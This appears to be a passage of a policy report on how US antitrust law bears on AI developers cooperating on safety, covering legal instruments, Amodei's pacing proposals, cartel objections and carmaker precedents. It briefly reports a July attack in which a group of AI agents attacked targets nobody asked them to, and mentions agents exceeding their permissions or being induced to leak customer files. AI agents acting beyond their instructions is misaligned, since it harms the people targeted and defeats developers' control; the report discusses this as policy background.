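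Kanter and Woodward are good authorities on what the Justice Department would challenge, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and the department's view may change with its leadership. Woodward was at least the third person to run the antitrust division in 2026, after Gail Slater, who left in February, and Assefi. President Trump had already nominated another lawyer, Adam Candeub, in July. A company planning a two-year research project could not assume that the official who reassured it would still be in office at the end.

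One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion conceded that leaving antitrust law alone "risks chilling procompetitive conduct" but still saw little reason to add a special exception.

### The enforcement record

No US agency is publicly known to have brought an antitrust case against AI developers for cooperating on safety. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions one new case about coordination between AI developers, which appears to be *Buist v. Anthropic*, a private class action. Brookings reported in 2024 that the FTC and the Justice Department were investigating deals and collaborations involving AI companies, but it did not name safety work as a target. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that enforcers should be wary of intervening in the AI market at all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust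 Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

This record suggests that developers have had little to fear from the government so far, though there would also be no cases if fear had kept companies from doing anything that might provoke one. Private lawsuits are now the more concrete danger. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei published his essay, so a company lawyer who advises against joint work can now cite a real lawsuit.

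### The carmakers' deal with California

An agency can also deter companies without accusing them of breaking the law. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a voluntary deal with California to keep reducing emissions from new cars. The first Trump administration was preparing to weaken the federal standards, and in August the president attacked the deal on Twitter. Within weeks, the Justice Department's antitrust division opened an inquiry into whether the carmakers had made an unlawful agreement with one another.

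It was reasonable to ask whether the carmakers had broken antitrust law. An agreement among competitors to exceed the legal standard may deprive buyers of cheaper, dirtier cars, much as European buyers lost inefficient washing machines. But if each carmaker dealt only with the state, there was no agreement between competitors to challenge.

The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. Four months later John Elias, a career lawyer in the antitrust division, told the House Judiciary Committee that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president's tweets. Makan Delrahim, who then led the division, had publicly defended the inquiry as ordinary enforcement.

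So the companies spent about five months under investigation over a deal that had a public purpose and was made with a state government. They did not abandon it, and in August 2020 California signed separate binding agreements with all four and with Volvo. The inquiry may still have discouraged other carmakers from joining.

The episode suggests that AI developers' risk of an inquiry depends partly on whether the government likes what they are doing. The second Trump administration wants companies to resist Chinese distillation but is much less sympathetic to a slowdown. Tom's Hardware quotes the president calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Regardless of what the law says, a careful lawyer might therefore expect trouble over a joint delay and very little over a shared list of suspicious accounts.

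### Other reasons not to cooperate

Commercial secrecy probably explains some of the reluctance. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand the risks. Section 1 seldom stops a company from informing the government on its own, so a company that stays silent must have another reason. That reason may still be legal, since Holland & Knight advise companies considering a pacing agreement to think about trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders as well as antitrust.

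Personal rivalry matters too, as *Just Security* concedes. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, and his company SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum. Antitrust law does not explain its absence, because the same law applies to the six companies that did join.

The competitive disadvantage of delay is harder to separate from the fear of antitrust law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the executives who signed the July 2026 statement on competitive pressure also asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In the 60-day example, competition keeps A from waiting alone, and antitrust law might keep A and B from signing a contract to wait together. Removing the legal obstacle would allow them to sign, but A might still refuse because it was ahead or did not trust B to comply.

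A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. *Just Security* suggests that several companies might allow more time, but only if their competitors did the same, and expects antitrust fears to prevent them from arranging this. The forecast is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any company has wanted to offer more time.

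### Evidence that would settle the question

Company records could show whether lawyers or executives were the obstacle. Suppose a developer's staff had proposed 40 joint safety projects with competitors. The law would be a serious barrier if management wanted to pursue 30 of them and the lawyers stopped 20, but it would hardly matter if management wanted only three. The *Buist* case may reveal some of these records, but the most useful ones may stay secret because companies can usually withhold confidential legal advice from the other side. Congress could instead ask each developer how many proposals it had considered and at what stage each one failed, without asking for the legal advice.

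A change in the rules would be a more convincing test. If the agencies announced that developers may plan joint measures against distillation, and the Forum's members began doing so within weeks, fear of antitrust law would probably explain their earlier inaction. If a year passed and nothing changed, that fear would look more like an excuse. Researchers would need to compare these joint measures with cooperation that the announcement did not cover, since a sudden increase in distillation could also push the companies to act.

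Developers could provide some of the evidence themselves by accepting Woodward's offer of a meeting and bringing a detailed plan they were ready to carry out. Preparing a plan takes time and presenting it exposes it to scrutiny, so a company that did both would show more willingness to cooperate than one that asked for a general exemption. A company that stayed away might still be willing, because the department's formal answers often take months and the work may be urgent.

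## What legal forms can protection take?

A developer that brings the Justice Department a detailed plan for joint safety work could receive anything from informal reassurance to a formal letter. Stronger protection requires a statute. Miller points out that several existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. They differ most in whom they bind, because customers and states can sue even when the federal agencies choose not to.

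### Why official encouragement is not immunity

The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) had more official support than AI developers have today. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of conduct, and it exempted companies from the antitrust laws if they followed a code the president had approved. Federal officials wanted oil prices to rise, but small refiners with little storage kept selling surplus petrol cheaply, which pulled down the market price. In 1935 and 1936 the major companies in the Midwest arranged to buy that surplus, each from one or more small refiners known as its "dancing partners".

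The companies argued that federal officials had known of the buying and encouraged it. The Supreme Court replied that the companies would not have gained immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programme or tacitly approved it. Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity, and the companies had not completed it. The Act had also ceased to operate in mid-1935, so earlier approval could not have covered what they did afterwards.

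This decision limits the legal value of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the system. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The terms it quotes include no antitrust protection, and a president's signature could not provide any without a statute.

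A company can carry out all four layers of control by itself, so they raise little difficulty under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The regular meetings are riskier. If two companies used one to agree to delay releases by 60 days, they could not rely on the accord as a defence, because it does not mention release dates and Congress has not exempted it from the Act.

The accord could still help the six companies in smaller ways. If they all hire outside auditors in the same month, the accord gives an innocent explanation for the timing. It also makes a criminal case less likely, because prosecutors would have to explain why the government encouraged the meetings.

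### The instruments compared

The table lists the instruments from weakest to strongest. The last column shows how each one applies to A and B's original contract, under which neither releases its model for 60 days.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Private and state claims | Time needed | Does it protect the 60-day contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Nobody, though agencies normally follow their own guidance | Both survive | Many months, sometimes years | Almost certainly not |
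| Business review letter | Nobody permanently; it states the Justice Department's current intention | Both survive | Usually months, but days in an emergency | Only against the department, which would probably refuse |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts | Both survive, but damages are single instead of triple after notification | Companies must notify the agencies within 90 days of signing | No, though it could protect joint testing |
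| Defense Production Act agreement | Courts, if the companies prove that they acted under the agreement | The companies have a defence to both | Probably several months | Yes, if the government approves the delay for national defence |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Courts, while the Act is in force | It blocks antitrust claims over covered exchanges | None | No |
| A law that orders the delay | Developers and courts | Antitrust claims over the required conduct would probably fail | Unpredictable | Yes |

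The contract gets real protection only if the government itself decides that the delay is necessary. The other instruments were designed mainly for research and sharing technical information, so they suit milder forms of safety cooperation much better.

### Agency guidance

Agencies can issue guidance, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in their 2014 cybersecurity statement. They explained that they would normally judge exchanges of threat information under the rule of reason, and that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement built on a letter from 2000, in which the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats.

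Guidance of this kind controls only how the agencies use their own discretion, according to Mondaq, although a court may find it persuasive in a case brought by a private party or a state. An agency can't create a new exemption by interpreting the law generously.

The agencies' broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration contained a numerical safety zone. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if the participants together had no more than 20% of each market it might affect. Suppose A has 12% of the market for AI models and B has 7%. Their combined share of 19% would have put a joint testing project inside the zone. If B had 9%, their combined share of 21% would have put the project outside it. The project could still have been legal, but they would have had to justify it on its merits.

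The 60-day contract would not have qualified for the zone at any market share, because the zone excluded agreements that are illegal per se. The zone also suited frontier safety work poorly. That work is most useful when the largest developers take part, and three leading companies could easily exceed the zone's 20% limit on combined market share.

The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines.

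Many antitrust lawyers want the old numerical thresholds back. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked its panel of antitrust experts, which includes former senior enforcers, what the new guidelines should address. Several called for the return of safety zones, and one said bright lines are very helpful when advising clients. Another wanted the agencies to revive Statement 6, a 1996 policy on information exchanges in health care that lawyers had relied on in many other industries for nearly three decades.

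Statement 6 protected surveys of prices and costs that met a few simple conditions. An independent party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The results also had to be presented so that nobody could work out what a particular provider charged.

AI developers could use a similar rule for statistics about accidents, such as how often agents exceed their permissions. It would be useless for warnings about jailbreaks, because a three-month delay would leave other developers' models exposed and the recipients need to know exactly how the attack works. A safe harbour for security warnings would have to limit the subject matter instead of the age of the data.

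The safe harbours that the Competitive Enterprise Institute requested and the Mercatus Center's presumption in favour of research ventures both take that approach. Either would make it easier for a company's lawyer to approve joint testing. An advantage of the Mercatus proposal is that evidence can rebut a presumption, so the agencies could still act if a research venture turned into an agreement on release dates. But neither proposal would have stopped the subscribers who filed *Buist*, because new guidelines would not bind them.

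The experts preferred guidance even more clearly in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of 17 November 2026 on agreements among AI developers to slow down, where most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several feared that Congress would write a rule that was incoherent, political or soon out of date. One preferred guidance because the agencies can easily amend or withdraw it.

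A developer may see that flexibility as a weakness. The 2000 guidelines were withdrawn after 24 years with no replacement, and a company that had planned a long research project around them would have lost its main reassurance partway through.

The respondents disagreed about what guidance should allow. One wanted guidance because they believed the agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety, a trade-off that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. Guidance based on that principle would mostly set out what developers may not do. Another respondent would prefer that the government directly regulate AI models before their release.

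The survey is useful as a sample of expert opinion, but it doesn't show how common each view is. The Chamber did not publish the number of respondents, and it asked them to choose between "no exemption" and "an exemption or guidance". The second option combined two very different remedies, and several respondents had to explain that they wanted only one of them.

The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidance by mid-November, when the Chamber's respondents were still asking for it. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidelines to cover threats from AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said that no AI company had yet asked his office for a meeting. Ferguson said the same week that he would be deeply sceptical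 of requests for an exemption.

AI companies might have got a quicker answer if they had asked for an update to the 2014 statement instead of the broad exemption that Law360 reported. An update could be short, would need no vote in Congress, and would cover the exchanges the companies already make through the Frontier Model Forum.

### Business review letters

General guidance covers everyone, but the Justice Department issues a business review letter to one company or group about one plan. The applicants describe their plan and supply supporting documents. The Department may ask for more information before saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and it can also decline to answer. The FTC issues advisory opinions through a similar procedure.

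The department's letters cover only proposed conduct, so A and B should apply before they start their joint testing project. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face the same limit with the working group that Chris Lehane described in September 2026. They could ask about a new standards body or a new exchange of information, but not about what they have already discussed.

The department normally publishes its letters and, eventually, the applicants' supporting material, except for any parts the applicants show should stay confidential. This is a drawback for developers with secrets, but it lets other companies see what the department will accept. Smaller developers could use a published letter to A and B as a model for their own projects.

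The usual objection is delay. Applicants often wait for months, and one of the Chamber's respondents asked for quicker replies. The agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer questions about COVID-19 projects within seven calendar days of receiving the necessary information. If A needed 60 days for extra tests, a seven-day review would be tolerable, but a six-month review would take three times as long as the tests.

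A letter also describes the department's intentions only at the time of writing. In 2015 the department told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, that it would not challenge new rules on patents. Five years later, under different leadership, the department criticised how people had relied on that letter and said the views in it were out of date, in a supplementary letter to the IEEE.

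States can disagree with the department even when it keeps its promise not to sue. In several recent merger cases, state attorneys general publicly disagreed with federal enforcers or brought their own actions, as National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* explains. When the Justice Department settled its case against the concert company Live Nation, a group of states continued the lawsuit and won a verdict, according to Semafor. That case did not involve a business review letter, but it suggests that states may well sue even when the department has promised not to.

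A letter would help A and B most with the rewritten version of their contract, which set up a joint testing project. A judge in a later private lawsuit might give weight to the enforcers' finding that each restriction had a good reason, but would be free to disagree.

### Research ventures and single damages

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is stronger because it binds courts. It requires them to judge research ventures under the rule of reason, including in cases under similar state laws. Companies can also reduce the damages they might owe by telling the Justice Department and the FTC the venture's members, nature and objectives within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes a notice.

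After notification, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, rather than three times its loss. This limit applies only to conduct that the notification describes, so a vague or incomplete notification gives less protection.

Suppose A and B's joint testing project might cost customers $100 million, and the companies estimate a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over it. Notification reduces their expected damages from $30 million (0.1 × 3 × $100 million) to $10 million, before interest and costs. That could change a cautious lawyer's advice, even though the customers can still sue. The Act also discourages weak claims by letting a court order a plaintiff who brings a frivolous case to pay the defendants' legal fees.

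This protection would not cover a ban on releasing the models, but the Act does let participants limit one another's outside research. The limit must be reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the venture's results or of secrets that a partner has contributed. A and B could probably agree that specialists who had examined the rival's model would not work on their own company's next model for a few months. That argument would be harder to apply to a halt in all training at both companies.

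Standards bodies have their own provisions. To qualify, a body must write voluntary standards through an open process, with a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The body that three large developers are planning would probably not meet those conditions unless it gave outsiders a real role. Even then, the limit on damages protects the body but not the competitors who take part in its work. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used a standards meeting to agree on a launch date, each could still owe triple damages.

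### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest existing law to a safe harbour for a coordinated delay. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when it finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies can use their compliance with such an agreement as a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws.

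The procedure gives officials a good deal of control. The sponsoring agency issues rules, and a federal official chairs the meetings at which companies develop the agreement. The attorney general must then find in writing, after consulting the FTC's chair, that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. To use the defence in a lawsuit, the companies must prove that they acted within the agreement's terms, and they lose it if they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

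The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to help companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. The agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. This was slow for an emergency, though faster than legislation usually passes.

That agreement was meant to get more masks and other equipment to hospitals, whereas A and B want to delay supplying customers. Section 708 does not plainly rule out a delay, and an official could reasonably conclude that a model able to attack power grids threatens national defence. The attorney general would still have to explain why a less restrictive step, such as each company testing its own model, would not be enough. A delay limited to models that had failed a particular cyber test would be much easier to defend than a general slowdown.

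The government would also have to want the agreement. An administration that promises not to "stifle" AI, to use the president's word, is unlikely to sponsor a joint slowdown, but it might be more willing to sponsor a joint defence against Chinese distillation.

### The cybersecurity exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a much simpler antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. They don't need anyone's approval, and the exemption covers helping to prevent or investigate an attack as well as sharing information. It also applies to state antitrust laws that match the federal ones.

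The Act was temporary from the start. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Exchanges after that date are protected only if Congress has renewed the Act, so a developer would need to confirm the renewal before relying on the exemption. Legal protection that can lapse between budget deals is poorly suited to companies that share information every day.

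Even when it is in force, the exemption covers some kinds of AI safety information more clearly than others. It would cover a warning that hackers are using stolen passwords to break into developers' servers. It would probably cover a method of getting an AI agent to leak a customer's files, since the method defeats a security control. A prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent is a harder case, because the danger is to people rather than to a computer system.

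The Act is also a poor fit for distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. A laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false identities and hides its network addresses may be doing more than that, but a company that only uses a model's answers in a forbidden way may not be. The Act does not permit companies to exchange customer lists or information about future competitive plans, or to organise a boycott.

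The exemption could not protect the 60-day contract, because delaying a model's release is not an exchange of information. It might protect A's message to B about a security flaw that made A want to wait. The bill introduced in July 2026 would provide a separate route for some cooperation on AI security.

### A law that orders the conduct

If a statute required A and B to wait for 60 days, they would need no agreement with each other. Even so, federal courts do not assume that a regulated industry is exempt from antitrust law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed claims against banks over how they sold newly issued shares, because the claims clearly conflicted with the government's close supervision of those sales. Without such a conflict, companies usually have to obey both the regulations and antitrust law. Congress could avoid a long dispute by stating in an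 AI law that complying with it does not violate the antitrust laws.

Developers may campaign together for such a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not violated the Sherman Act by lobbying jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. A and B could therefore ask Congress together for a compulsory 60-day delay, but they could not agree to observe the delay before Congress required it.

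Dario Amodei, who had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in September, moved towards this approach on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
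2. **Testing and auditing.** A public agency, or an outside body that the government has approved, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees, so that they could check how the company's safety measures worked in practice.
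4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

The fourth principle's 60 to 90 days are similar in length to the period in A and B's contract, but the restriction is different. Under the principle, A could sell its new model on the first day, as long as its researchers did not use the model to build a better one. Customers would lose little at first, but later models might arrive more slowly. Suppose each generation takes 120 days to build and depends heavily on help from the last. Adding 60 days would cut the pace from about three generations a year to two. The real effect would probably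 be smaller, because researchers could do some of the work with older models during the wait.

Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep humans involved in development and give them more time for safety tests. Anthropic will try a 14-day version alone. It also delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Both decisions are unilateral, so Section 1 does not apply unless Anthropic made them as part of an understanding with a rival.

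The second and fifth principles are closer to the 60-day example because a regulator could keep an unsafe model off the market. If the regulator stopped only the developer whose model failed a test, that developer would again have a reason to hide bad results, though embedded evaluators would make this harder.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it is strong enough. He points out that the main laboratories already test their models, and that a determined company could satisfy a reporting rule without making its model safer. He also thinks companies have given evaluators less access than they promised. These are good reasons to judge a mandate by how much power it gives a regulator to block a release. A law that required only a report would still let A and B release on the same day as before.

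Amodei wrote, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Antitrust protection is compatible with that rule. A company that waited 60 days to release a model because the law required it would not owe damages to customers who wanted the model sooner, but it could still owe damages to people the model later harmed because of the company's negligence.

Congress may take a long time to act. Democrats are due to take control in January 2027, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος notes, but President Trump can veto a bill he thinks would slow the industry.

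A state might act sooner, and Amodei argues that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Federal antitrust law leaves them considerable room. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to support prices, holding that the Sherman Act does not restrain a state acting as a government. Private companies are also protected if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises their conduct. California could therefore order a 60-day delay and enforce it. If it merely invited A and B to agree on the length of the delay, and nobody from the state reviewed the result, Section 1 would apply to their agreement.

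## Would a safe harbour become cover for a cartel?

A law that let A and B hold back their models for 60 days would protect them whether they used the time for safety tests or only wanted to pause competition. Critics of the pacing campaign fear that companies would use a safe harbour mainly to avoid competing. They can point to an American case and a European case in which the authorities accused carmakers of using joint technical work to do less about pollution.

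### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He conceded that the attack did little damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

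Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards for the test, and that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his forecast. The criticism is fair, because the attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, but poor evidence of how soon they could threaten the whole internet.

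Amodei does not want to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on making models behave as intended. He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
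2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The antitrust problem arises mainly in the second step. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as writing that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But according to Holland & Knight, he also suggested that developers could limit the computing power they use for training, the kind of training they do, and their use of AI to improve AI. Miller describes him as asking for permission to discuss joint limits on pace, while The New Indian Express takes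 him to be asking for permission to agree on them.

A waiver that covered discussing limits but not agreeing on them would do little to make pacing lawful. Suppose A and B discussed under such a waiver whether 60 days was long enough for testing, and both then waited 60 days. A customer could still sue over the delay and would probably quote the discussion as evidence. If the waiver also covered an agreement to wait, it would protect an output restriction and would be hard to call narrow.

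Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed something narrower. Their exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

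By late November, Amodei was describing his second step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. That gives governments a larger role than the September version did, in which companies coordinated and governments helped.

### Regulation and immunity together

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He was giving his personal opinion. He distrusts the combination more than either request alone, and at the same event he called it "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from challengers.

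His suspicion has a sound economic basis. A cartel normally attracts new competitors, because customers who can't get what they want from its members look elsewhere. Expensive regulation can keep those competitors out, and immunity prevents enforcers and customers from breaking up the cartel in court. Companies that obtained both would have removed the two main threats to their position.

Il Foglio describes Amodei's first step as a classic case of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily and asked governments to require them of its competitors, who may find them harder to afford. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei plays both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called a "Bootleggers and Baptists" alliance. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they wanted people to drink less and the bootleggers because they wanted to sell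 alcohol illegally.

Evaluators could be expensive. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, which few start-ups could afford.

Regulators can charge companies different amounts. Amodei wants rules for frontier companies, so a start-up well behind the frontier might be exempt. But the rules would start to apply just as the start-up began to threaten the leaders. Fees that rose with revenue would reduce the burden.

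David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. "Duopoly" fits poorly, because Google and SpaceXAI sell competing models. A company that sincerely feared its own technology might also ask for both regulation and an exemption, so that it could cooperate with willing rivals at once and have the law restrain the others later. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the developers want an exemption because they do not want to hold back alone while rivals race ahead.

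The request is therefore weak evidence of motives, but Ferguson's warning is still useful. Congress could address his concern by granting only one of the two. If a public body sets a compulsory delay, the companies do not need to agree on one privately, so they do not need immunity to do so.

### Rules that smaller rivals did not write

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that if AI is as consequential as its developers claim, its rules cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

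A rule can favour the companies that propose it even when it treats every company alike. The proposed limit on using AI to improve AI could do this. Suppose a large developer has 2,000 researchers and AI systems that do the work of 1,000 more, while a start-up has 100 researchers and AI systems that do the work of 400. If both had to stop using AI for research, the large developer would lose a third of its research capacity and the start-up would lose 80%. Large developers might propose this rule for honest reasons and never notice its effect on companies unlike themselves.

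On the other hand, smaller rivals would gain from a slowdown that didn't bind them. If A and B held back their new models for 60 days, Cohere would have that much longer to catch up and win over impatient customers. Outsiders usually benefit from a cartel's restraint for the same reason. Gomez therefore has less to fear from a voluntary agreement among the leaders than from lawmakers later using it as a template, or from cloud providers imposing its terms on the companies that rent their computers.

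Giving small companies a vote would only partly help, since they have their own commercial reasons to prefer weak rules. A public body that hears from companies of every size and decides for itself would be a better answer to Gomez.

### Who may set the pace

The communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks companies should not make this decision at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

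Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and carries severe penalties. Evaluators at Anthropic might sit beside people with the same skills who earned five times as much, so many evaluators would eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's funders matched that pay, the evaluators would depend on those funders instead. Karpf thinks the likely result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

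Amodei names METR, which investigated the July attack, as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties make METR a poor choice as the sole judge of whether Anthropic has kept a promise, though they do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

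Hanley and Rao called the exemption request a ruse, but they also offer a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They evidently think some talks may have to begin before Congress acts.

Amodei agrees with much of this criticism. In the September essay he wrote that the most effective way to pace AI is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", including those unwilling to cooperate. In November, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

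No one authorised the current pace of AI development either. A developer that releases a dangerous model puts strangers at risk without asking them, just as a group of developers that delays a useful model deprives people of its benefits. But a company that decides alone can lose customers to a rival that decides differently, and an agreement between them removes that check. The case for public authority is therefore stronger when developers decide together, even if they decide to be cautious.

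Anthropic's lobbying gives Karpf's charge some support. A draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices reached the press in September, and it contained no version of the pacing plan. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the explanation of Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the company was "still working on if or how they can be converted into policy language". Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the draft overrode so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. But Anthropic has since moved towards stricter oversight. The principles Amodei published in November would let states go further than federal law in most areas.

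### Liability instead of an agreement

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argues that AI companies can be held to account without new rules. She wrote in September that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books", according to Mondaq. A company that sells a dangerous product can already face a government case or a claim for damages. If those threats are strong enough, each developer will test for another 60 days out of self-interest, without needing its rivals to promise the same.

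Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to strengthen the threats. At a Senate hearing on 30 September he opposed giving the companies an exemption or a role in writing the regulations, and added, "No to them colluding any further." MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he planned a bill to make companies liable for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly, and to make people who deployed agents recklessly liable too. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and did not build reasonable safeguards.

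Liability has an advantage over every form of safe harbour, because it gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring them to talk to each other. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose releasing a model now has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and a delay would remove the danger. The delay is worth $20 billion to the public (1% of $2 trillion). If the developer is worth $500 billion, its expected loss from releasing now is at most $5 billion (1% of $500 billion). A developer that considered only its own losses would refuse a delay that cost it $8 billion.

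Damages also come too late, because they stay small until a fault causes serious harm. The July attack revealed a serious fault but caused little economic loss, so OpenAI would have owed little compensation even under strict liability. Criminal penalties could solve some of this problem, but a company that can't pay its victims can't pay a larger fine either. The penalties would have more effect if prosecutors could also charge executives.

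Amodei thinks both regulation and liability are needed, which seems right for catastrophic risks. For ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, Khan and Hawley have the better argument, and a joint slowdown would be an expensive way to prevent such harms.

### The smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four leading American carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing equipment that reduced air pollution.

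The carmakers pooled their research, and in 1955 they agreed to license pollution-control patents to one another without charge. This looked public-spirited, since all of them could use a better device if one company found it. But according to the government, it also meant that no company could gain an advantage by inventing one. The companies had also allegedly agreed to assess outside inventors' patents jointly and to install new devices only on a common date.

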